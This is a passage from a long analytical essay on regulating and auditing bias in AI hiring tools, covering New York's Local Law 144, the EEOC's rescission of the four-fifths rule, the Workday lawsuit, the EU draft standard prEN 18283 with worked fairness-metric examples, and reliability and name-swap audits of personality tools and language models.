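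The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, has more power than a group of students, but it didn't find much either. New York's State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible instances of non-compliance, where the department had found one. Some of these may not be actual breaches, and one company could account for several, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

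The department had the most trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. Those are the employers an inspector most needs to find. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work well, because applicants who don't know that a tool scored them wouldn't know to complain about it.

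The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the department committed to adopting most of them. In June, Thrift (2026) told employers in *The NYC Local Law 144 Bias Audit Just Got Real* that a "paper risk" was becoming a real one. Thrift writes for a company that sells to businesses, and such companies gain from alarmed readers, so a list of fines would be better evidence of that risk.

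### The federal retreat

While New York was promising to enforce its ratios, the federal government was abandoning its own. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the commission's approach was constitutional. On 9 June the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that it was not.

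The opinion's main argument is that liability for unequal numbers will tempt employers to even them out by deciding by race, since almost every hiring criterion affects some group more than another. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that a disparity should create liability only when it strongly suggests hidden intent to discriminate.

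It also reduces what the employer has to prove. Aptitude tests and other selection procedures would count as job-related from the start, and the employer would have to show only a rational business purpose. An employer whose tool ranked CVs by their similarity to those of past hires could probably meet that standard without any evidence that similar people do the job well. This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the court rejected an intelligence test because no evidence linked it to job performance. The incentive problem is real, though. In *Ricci*, an employer responded to a disparity by discarding the results instead of examining the test.

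In July the federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that selection be job-related. On 8 December the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) confirms that the commission approved this as a final rule. The National Law Review describes an earlier government timetable in which the rule would take effect in January 2027.

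The same day, also by 2–1, the commission stopped requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex each year. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) quotes Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against the change: "Erasing data won't erase discrimination." Lucas argues that companies had misused the figures to hire by race and sex, and that the EEOC can still demand data when it investigates.

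Title VII hasn't changed. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the June opinion does not end disparate-impact lawsuits by private individuals or under state law. The EEOC's rescission doesn't bind other agencies, and the Labor Department's copy of the Guidelines was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June, as eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) shows. New York's audits can continue as before because the city's rules have their own definition of the impact ratio. But employers defending a tool in court will no longer have the EEOC's instructions on what counts as good evidence.

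### A trigger with nothing attached

A lottery would do very well in a New York bias audit. If an employer drew names from a hat, every group's selection rate would be about the same and every ratio would be close to 1, although the method tells the employer nothing about who can do the job. Now take a warehouse that hires only people with a forklift licence, which 40% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants hold. Its ratio is 0.5, and few people would call the requirement unfair if the job is driving a forklift. The ratio looks only at outcomes and takes no account of whether the tool picks good workers. (Other definitions of fairness compare a tool's mistakes across groups, which requires knowing who would have been good.)

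Defenders of the rule reply that it was only meant to start an inquiry. When the warehouse fails the four-fifths test, somebody asks why, and the employer cites the forklifts as the reason. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC before Lucas, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law's central question is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" On this view, investigators can use low ratios to decide which of thousands of employers to ask.

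I think this is an accurate account of the 1978 Guidelines, which have exceptions in both directions and let an employer with a low ratio justify its procedure. But the defence only addresses good tools that fail, like the forklift rule. It doesn't address bad tools that pass, because a passing ratio ends the inquiry before anyone asks whether the tool is relevant to the job. Validation also costs money, so an employer may find it cheaper to adjust the tool until the ratio reaches 0.8. In 1991 Congress banned the crudest way of doing this, which was to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. An employer can still drop the inputs that widen the gap, whether or not they are useful.

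The defence is much weaker for New York City. Local Law 144 takes the ratio from the federal scheme but leaves out the second step, validation. It doesn't require anyone to validate a tool with a ratio of 0.5, or the auditor to check whether high scorers make good employees. Unless an applicant sues, a low ratio doesn't trigger any further step. The city could fix this without setting a pass mark by requiring any employer whose tool has a ratio below 0.8 to publish its evidence that the tool relates to the job.

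### State rules and the Workday case

Some states now regulate these tools directly. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intend it, and has required them to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring tools took effect in October 2025. They require employers to keep the related data for four years, and whether an employer tested for bias can be relevant to its defence. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 requiring reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, including hiring tools, but later postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026.

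The case that could matter most began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says Workday's algorithms discriminated on all three grounds, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers and employment agencies, so a supplier can sell a tool in New York without answering for the results. Mobley is trying to hold the supplier responsible. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that a June 2026 ruling let the claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there.

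The age claim has gone furthest in the case, though neither the four-fifths rule nor New York's audits cover age. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions, and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. The case concerns three features, which match CVs to job postings, measure how well an application fits a vacancy, and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure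 them.

No court has decided whether the tools discriminate. A court that reaches that question will have to choose which applicants to count together, and the choice could determine the result. Suppose employer A has 1,000 applicants, 800 of them men, and selects half of the men and half of the women. Employer B also has 1,000 applicants, 800 of them women, and selects a tenth of each sex. Each employer has an impact ratio of 1, but together they select 420 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, for a ratio of 0.43. Pooling can also hide a disparity, if one employer's bias against women offsets another's against men. Workday says the proposed classes cover millions of applications to hundreds of employers over six years, so a single ratio for all of them would mean very little. A fair calculation would treat each job at each employer separately, using records that Workday and its customers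 have but the applicants don't.

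## The European draft standard on bias, applied to hiring

The European draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, allows measures of a tool's mistakes as well as its selection rates, and requires the provider to choose among them. Recruiters have had little guidance of this kind. *AI at work* (2021) found only a few standards for AI in human resources, including a German specification for selecting staff by video.

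### What the draft requires

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to harm people's health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The Act doesn't define bias. It also gives no guidance on how to comply with discrimination law, as Mittelstadt (2024) points out in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a guide for the public bodies that deal with discrimination.

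The draft standard covers bias from the design of the algorithm as well as from data, according to DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that a separate draft on datasets, prEN 18284, refers to the bias standard normatively. A provider therefore can't fully follow the dataset standard without also following the parts of the bias standard that it refers to.

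Under the current draft, as Napolitano describes it, the provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That list includes sex, ethnic origin, age and disability, but also language, property and birth, which the EU's employment directives don't mention. For each risk, the provider chooses a metric, justifies it and, before running the test, sets the error it will tolerate. The results go into a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation. The draft requires a limit but lets the provider choose it, as does CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management.

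The draft also requires evidence that a system is acceptable, instead of presuming that it is. In an invented example, a provider tolerates a gap in sensitivity of ten percentage points between two groups. The tool finds 40 of 50 qualified applicants in group A and 24 of 30 in group B. Both figures are 80%, so the measured gap is zero, but with so few people the confidence interval for the true gap extends 18 points in either direction. The tool would pass a test that presumed it was fair, but it fails if the whole interval has to stay within ten points, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial. To pass, the provider would need about 125 qualified applicants in each group, even if the measured gap stayed at zero.

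The draft standard requires providers to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. For the call-centre tool, the output is the shortlist and the outcome is who gets a job. If recruiters tend to pass over the older people on a balanced shortlist, a provider who does only the mandatory tests won't find out.

Work on the standard began in November 2024, and the draft opened for public comment in October 2026. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone in a member country can comment at this stage, without belonging to a national standards body. If the comment period lasts the usual twelve weeks and the remaining steps go as quickly as they did for EN 18286, the standard could reach the Official Journal around October 2027, two months before the duties for recruitment tools begin.

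### Bias that nobody wanted

The official scope listed by DIN includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". On a plain reading, this lets the regulated companies decide what counts as bias.

Mittelstadt gives the example of a CV-screening tool that has learned to associate career breaks with poor performance, and so marks down people who took parental leave. This bias is unwanted because nobody asked for it. If the call-centre employer's specification had said that the tool should prefer people with no gaps in their employment, the same bias would be wanted, even though its effect on mothers would not change.

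The awkward phrase follows from ISO/IEC's definition of bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others. Any tool that ranks applicants treats them differently on purpose, so the committee needed some word to separate a preference for forklift licences from a preference for certain surnames. "Unlawful" would have required it to settle legal questions in advance. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) describes standards bodies as having to choose between deciding such questions themselves, for which they arguably lack the legitimacy, and finding a consensus that may not exist.

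The loophole is also narrower than it looks. The scope uses the word "includes", so the standard may cover other bias too, although ETUC summarises it as addressing bias that the provider or deployer does not intend. Article 10 applies regardless of the provider's intent, and a provider gets no presumption of conformity for a bias that falls outside the standard. In practice, though, a provider who has specified a preference for unbroken employment has little reason to measure its effect on mothers. Without that measurement, the bias profile has no figure for anyone to challenge.

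Equality bodies have already dealt with a company that defended its bias as intentional. Napolitano reports that the campaign group Global Witness placed job adverts on Facebook without targeting either sex. In France, Facebook showed the advert for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time, compared with 6% for the mechanics advert. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that its algorithms are meant to reach the people most interested, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. The Dutch human rights institute and the French equality regulator both found the practice discriminatory in 2025, and Meta rejected the French decision. If they had measured bias against Meta's own specification, they would have found none, because the algorithm was doing what Meta had designed it to do.

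### Five ways to compare two groups

The committee can draw on ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report known as TR 24027, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025) proposes to adopt unchanged in India. It describes 23 sources of bias, such as mistakes in labelling data and people's preference for others like themselves. It also lists four measures of fairness, all of which come from sorting applicants into four counts:

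- TP: qualified and selected
- FP: unqualified but selected
- FN: qualified but rejected
- TN: unqualified and rejected

The table gives the usual formulas for the four measures and adds *predictive parity*, which is equal precision across groups.

| Measure | What must be equal in every group | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ all applicants |
| Equality of opportunity | Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) |
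| Predictive equality | False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) |
| Equalized odds | Sensitivity and false positive rate | Both of the two above |
| Predictive parity | Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) |

Real figures are almost never exactly equal across groups, so each measure needs a tolerance. The four-fifths rule, for instance, is demographic parity with a tolerance of 20%.

The measures also require different data. To check demographic parity, an employer needs only each applicant's group and the tool's decision. To check predictive parity, it must also know how the selected applicants performed in the job. The other three also depend on how the rejected applicants would have performed, so in practice an employer can test them only on past hires.

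### The same tool, fair and unfair

Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and 50 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. The tool finds 80% of the qualified people in both groups and wrongly selects 20% of the unqualified ones. The first two columns of figures show the result. The last two show what happens if the provider changes the decision threshold for group B to equalise something else. (All the figures are invented.)

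| | Group A | Group B, same threshold | Group B, lower threshold | Group B, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 50 | 38 | 50 | 25 |
| Of these, qualified | 40 | 24 | 27 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 90% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 33% | 7% |
| Precision | 80% | 63% | 54% | 80% |
| Impact ratio | | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With the same threshold, equalized odds holds, because qualified people have the same chance of being recommended in both groups, and so do unqualified people. But the impact ratio is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule, and a recommendation is less reliable for group B, where more than a third of the shortlist is unqualified. Recruiters who notice this may start to distrust every candidate from that group, including the 24 qualified ones.

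Lowering the threshold for group B achieves demographic parity but reduces precision. Raising it achieves predictive parity, but the tool misses a third of group B's qualified applicants and selects half as many people from group B as from group A. A provider could pick any of the three columns, write a reasonable justification and report that the tool is fair.

Separate thresholds also create a legal problem. Treating an applicant less favourably because of ethnicity is direct discrimination in EU law, and the exceptions for positive action are narrow. A provider who discovers this trade-off may therefore have no lawful way to get from one column's results to another's except by changing the tool.

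### Why a better tool doesn't remove the conflict

The selection rate in any group depends on the share of qualified people in it, p:

selection rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate

If sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives:

gap in selection rates = (gap in p) × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

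In the example, the gap is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the difference between selection rates of 50% and 38%. The gap is zero only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if the tool selects qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make it useless. Improving the tool widens the gap. A perfect tool would select 50 people from group A and 30 from group B, for an impact ratio of 0.60.

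Chouldechova (2017) worked out the corresponding relation for precision in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × sensitivity

Suppose the provider requires 80% sensitivity and 80% precision in both groups. The false positive rate then has to be 20% in group A but about 9% in group B, so an unqualified person from group A is more than twice as likely to reach the shortlist as one from group B. When the share of qualified people differs between the groups, sensitivity, precision and the false positive rate can't all be equal. The only exceptions are tools that never select an unqualified person and tools that never select a qualified one.

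Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: a score must mean the same probability in both groups, the average score of qualified people must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of unqualified people. All three can hold only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the tool predicts perfectly. They also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if one of those two situations is close to true.

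According to Napolitano, the draft standard acknowledges that providers can't optimise every bias metric at once. This is better than simply requiring "unbiased" AI, which would let a provider report only the metric its tool satisfied.

These results don't show whether the groups really differ. In the example, "qualified" might mean that a supervisor gave a good rating. Suppose supervisors overlooked 20 good workers in group B, so that both groups actually have 50. If the tool treats those 20 like everyone else with a poor rating, it selects 4 of them. It therefore selects 28 of group B's 50 good workers, or 56%, compared with 80% in group A. Equalized odds would still hold perfectly in a test based on the ratings. Demographic parity is the only one of the five measures that doesn't depend on the ratings, so there is good reason to report it even when the provider has chosen another.

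### Treating bias after finding it

ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), a technical specification numbered TS 12791, covers how to treat bias from a system's first plans until its withdrawal. It places acceptance criteria at the planning stage, before anyone has built a model, and then covers labelling and adjusting the data, testing the data, testing the running system, and checking again when something outside the system changes. Separate sections cover systems that several organisations build together and pre-trained models, which the provider may not have trained itself.

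Its techniques change either the data or the training. For the call-centre tool, a provider might give good workers from group B more weight in the training data, or penalise the model during training whenever its sensitivity differs between groups. Deleting an input such as career breaks may do little, because the model can often infer them from dates of employment. The Commission's original request to the standards bodies called this danger "proxy discrimination", as Davis and Schmidt record.

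A provider can also meet a fairness measure by making the tool worse. Suppose it finds 80% of the qualified people in group A and 60% in group B. Lowering group A's figure to 60% would satisfy equality of opportunity exactly without helping anyone in group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call this "leveling down". A limit on the gap between groups therefore also needs a minimum sensitivity for each group, just as a limit on a drop in AUROC needs a minimum AUROC.

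CEN approved TS 12791 in October 2024 for an initial three years, with a review after two years on whether to turn it into a full European standard. That review fell due just as prEN 18283 went out for comment. Davis and Schmidt observe that the documents Europe has adopted so far avoid directly addressing the nature of bias. They think the new standard could fail by being too vague to help providers or too prescriptive for the range of systems it has to cover.

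### What a court would ask

EU law prohibits *indirect discrimination*, in which an apparently neutral rule puts people from a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend the rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The EU directives set no minimum size for the disadvantage.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that this leaves judges to decide in each case whom to compare, how much disadvantage is too much and whether the justification holds. The table of metrics covers none of these decisions. A court looking at the call-centre tool, with its impact ratio of 0.76, might compare all applicants, or only those who speak the customers' language. If it found the disadvantage serious, it could still accept the tool because high scorers do the job better, or reject it because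 a short telephone test would have worked as well and excluded fewer people.

The Court of Justice has avoided setting a number that a provider could use as a tolerance. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court thought the difference didn't look considerable on its face, but added that a smaller one could count if it persisted over a long period.

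Supporters of a testable rule can reply that courts already rely on statistics, and that the directives themselves mention statistical evidence as one way to establish indirect discrimination. A provider with hundreds of customers also can't wait for a judge's opinion before each release, and if nobody gives it a rule, it will make up its own or test nothing.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accept part of this, since they propose their own statistic. *Conditional demographic disparity* compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the accepted ones, after dividing the applicants by relevant factors such as the job they applied for. For the two invented employers in the Workday discussion, it would correctly show no disparity, unlike the pooled impact ratio. But the result depends on which factors someone chooses. If a provider divides applicants by years of unbroken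 employment, the disadvantage to mothers largely disappears from the figures.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell intend their statistic as evidence for a court to weigh, and this seems the right use for the metrics in prEN 18283 as well. Providers need a test they can run before a release, but its result shouldn't be a verdict on legality. Once the standard is cited in the Official Journal, following it will bring a presumption of conformity with the AI Act but not with the equality directives, so a rejected applicant can still sue an employer whose tool passed every test in its bias profile.

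### How equality bodies could use the documents

Rejected applicants have trouble getting evidence. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, though a court may consider the employer's refusal to disclose this. The AI Act doesn't change this much. Napolitano points out that people affected by a system have no right to know in advance which fairness objective the provider chose or what bias the provider considers acceptable.

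Equality bodies have more power. Under Article 77, they can obtain any documentation the Act requires, as long as they need it for their work and their government has named them for this purpose. If the documents aren't enough, they can ask the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, to organise a test of the system. Mittelstadt, writing for Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, regards these two powers as their main means of detecting discrimination by algorithms, especially because most providers assess themselves.

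The guide advises them to examine how the provider decided which biases were unwanted, rather than expect standards to determine whether a bias is illegal. That decision process can itself be biased, for instance if it ignores people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. The guide also advises them to read the *datasheets* and *model cards*, which summarise where the data came from and how the model performs. For the call-centre tool, these should show that "qualified" meant a supervisor's rating.

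An equality body would benefit from asking for the raw counts too. If the bias profile reports only that sensitivity is 80% in both groups, the investigator can't tell that precision is 63% in one of them. The four counts for each group are enough to calculate all five measures, and they show how small the groups were. A provider who has followed the draft will already have these counts.

Mittelstadt also recommends *fundamental rights impact assessments*, in which a deployer sets out whom a system could harm and how. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) argues that fairness metrics could give these assessments measurable criteria. The European Commission has published a draft template for them (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). They will often be missing in hiring, because the duty falls mainly on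 public bodies and companies that provide public services. A public hospital that screens nurses' applications with AI would have to write an assessment, but an ordinary private call centre would not.

### Measuring bias without the data

Every measure in the table requires the provider to know who belongs to which group. Employers usually know applicants' sex and can often work out their age. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data and prohibits their use unless an exception applies, so many European employers never ask about them. A company can therefore comply with data protection law without knowing whether its tool disadvantages disabled people.

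As an exception, Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. Providers had to restrict access to the data, keep it from other organisations, and delete it once they had corrected the bias or the storage period had ended.

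The exception was of limited use in hiring because it did not cover deployers such as employers, who are the ones able to question applicants. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments moved the exception to a new Article 4a, extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, and relaxed "strictly necessary" to "necessary". Parliament and the Council accepted the wider exception in their negotiating positions but restored the stricter wording. Critics of a wider exception have a point, since a file listing applicants' ethnicity and disabilities could do serious damage if it leaked or reached the recruiters.

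A provider with permission to use the data still has to collect it. Applicants can decline to answer, and those who fear discrimination have good reason to. If an employer asks after announcing its decisions, rejected applicants may be less willing to reply, which would make every group's selection rate look higher than it was. Once the data is deleted, a provider who wants to test the tool again a year later may have to collect it again.

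Some testers guess ethnicity from names or postcodes instead. These guesses can themselves count as sensitive data, and mistakes in them tend to hide the gap the tester is looking for. For example, the tool that selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B has an impact ratio of 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the guesses are right for 80% of the people in each group, whether or not the tool selected them, each labelled group is a mixture of both. The selection rates then appear to be 47.6% for A and 40.4% for B, which gives a ratio of 0.85, and the tool seems to pass.

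## The same applicant, a different score: testing the reliability of hiring tools

To measure bias between groups, an employer needs data it often lacks, such as applicants' ethnicity. A simpler test, which the employer can run without that data, is to give the tool the same applicant twice and compare the scores.

### What psychologists ask of a selection test

The New York teacher's scores of 6 and 96 lacked *test-retest reliability*. Psychologists estimate this by giving the same people a test twice and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the two sets match perfectly, and 0 means the first score doesn't help predict the second. The kind of validity employers care about most is *predictive validity*, the correlation between applicants' scores and how well they later do the job.

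*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) uses a textbook rule that tests used to make decisions about individuals need a reliability of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95. If scores follow a bell curve and the employer passes the top half, about 14% of applicants would still get a different result on a second test at a reliability of 0.90, and about 10% at 0.95, compared with 50% at a reliability of zero.

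Poor reliability also limits how well a test can predict anything:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the job ratings)

Suppose a trait has a true correlation of 0.5 with job performance, a test of that trait has a reliability of 0.8, and supervisors' performance ratings have a reliability of 0.5 (invented figures). The employer will observe a correlation of only 0.5 × √0.4, or about 0.32. Good reliability doesn't guarantee predictive validity, though. An applicant's shoe size would be nearly the same on a second measurement, but it wouldn't help an employer choose call-centre staff.

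The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the American professional body for this field, has guidance on AI-based assessments. The guidance, which is not law, says that scores should predict job performance or another relevant outcome, stay consistent when someone is assessed again, and be fair. It also says that developers should document their decisions so that others can check them.

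### Two personality tools, 2020–2021

Humantic AI and Crystal estimated people's personalities from their CVs or LinkedIn profiles and let employers rank candidates by how well they matched an ideal candidate. Both tools scored people on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness, and Humantic AI also scored five other traits. Between November 2020 and September 2021, Rhea and colleagues paid for subscriptions and tested both tools on documents from 94 graduate students at New York University.

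They changed details that should not affect a personality score, such as the file format of a CV, and measured stability in two main ways. *Rank-order stability* is the correlation between the scores before and after the change, with 0.90 as the pass mark. *Locational stability* is whether scores tend to move up or down overall. A tool that added ten points to the score of every PDF CV would have perfect rank-order stability, but it would favour applicants who sent PDFs over those who sent Word files.

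The table gives the lowest and highest correlation among the traits that each tool scored.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the CV | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn link added to the CV | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of CV | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| Same CV scored a month later | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

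The file-format row is a little unfair to Crystal, because Crystal was tested on PDFs and plain text, while Humantic AI was tested on PDFs and Word files, which keep more of the layout. Still, when the CV was a PDF instead of plain text, two students' steadiness scores in Crystal rose from about 30 to about 60, and two others' fell by about half.

Humantic AI had trouble with links because, when a CV contained both a LinkedIn link and an email address, the tool took information from LinkedIn and stored the address. When Rhea and colleagues then submitted a PDF that was blank except for that address, the tool returned the same personality profile.

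Some of the low correlations have causes other than the tools themselves. People edit their LinkedIn profiles over several months, and some of the Humantic AI comparisons involved scores produced four months apart. The students were also similar, all in technical subjects at one university. When people differ little, measurement error makes up more of the variation in their scores, which lowers the correlation. These factors do not explain Crystal's results for CVs and LinkedIn profiles well, because the tool scored both on the same day. For dominance, the correlation was 0.23. An employer that passed the top half on that trait would reach a different decision for about 42% of the students depending on which document it used, close to the 50% expected if it chose at random.

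Both products have had five years to change, so these figures are weak evidence of how they perform now. The audit also tested only reliability, not whether the scores were relevant to the job. The publisher of DiSC, the personality model behind the four shared traits, advises against using it for pre-employment screening.

### Changing only the name

More recent audits mostly test large language models, which employers now use to read and rank CVs. The method comes from experiments on human recruiters, in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names. In one American experiment with about 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

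Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar experiment on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real job adverts. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

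The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results could be chance given how many models the researchers tested. The other four showed no statistically significant difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

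The same experiment can test for robustness and for discrimination, because it produces two different numbers:

flip rate = pairs with different answers ÷ all pairs

gap = (pairs where only the White name passes − pairs where only the Black name passes) ÷ all pairs

The table shows both for three of the models. The counts for Llama and Gemma are calculated from the published totals and gaps.

| | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-31B |
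|---|---|---|---|
| Only the White name passes | 953 | 1,460 | 193 |
| Only the Black name passes | 443 | 2,183 | 354 |
| Flip rate | 5.8% | 15.2% | 2.3% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 2.12 | −3.01 | −0.67 |

The flip rate is the failure rate from the ISO/IEC draft on robustness, with a change of name as the perturbation. The gap shows whether the flips favour one group. If Llama's 3,643 flips had favoured each group equally often, its gap would have been zero, and an audit of group differences would have found no problem. About one pair in seven would still have received different answers because of the name.

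Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, call this second pattern "symmetric instability". They had four models write nearly a million summaries of CVs, changing only the names. The factual sentences stayed much the same, but the sentence on how well the applicant suited the job varied more. Another model then used the summaries to make simulated hiring decisions, and those differences made its decisions less stable without consistently favouring any group.

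A flip rate needs a control, because a model can give different answers to an identical request. Nghiem and colleagues therefore ran every version twice. Gao and colleagues used a setting that should make a model's answers repeatable, but it doesn't always work, so some of their flips may have nothing to do with names. A second control is to change one White name to another. If that flips as many decisions as changing a White name to a Black one, the model is unstable but probably not reacting to race.

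*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) isolates instability in another way, using software that searches a pool of candidates. The researchers gave every candidate in the pool the same name, then changed it to another name for all of them. This could not give any candidate an advantage, yet in pools of 50 the top candidate changed in 45.5% of trials.

### Why the audits disagree

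*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) also changed only the name but found no clear bias. The study sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 comparisons between groups planned in advance was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

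By contrast, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found an advantage for men. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. Keita and colleagues also describe an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic details about the employer led to gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

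These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the audits measured different things. A model could recommend more women for interviews and still predict lower salaries for them. An employer that uses a model for both tasks would need to test both.

The audits also signalled gender differently. Keita and colleagues changed names, titles and pronouns, but they also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up on 300 CVs, they used the same descriptive words for both sexes. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three fifths of the original gap. The rest came from the wording, so the original gap partly reflects how models value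 "technical lead" against "people manager".

Even two cues that signal the same group can give different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue.

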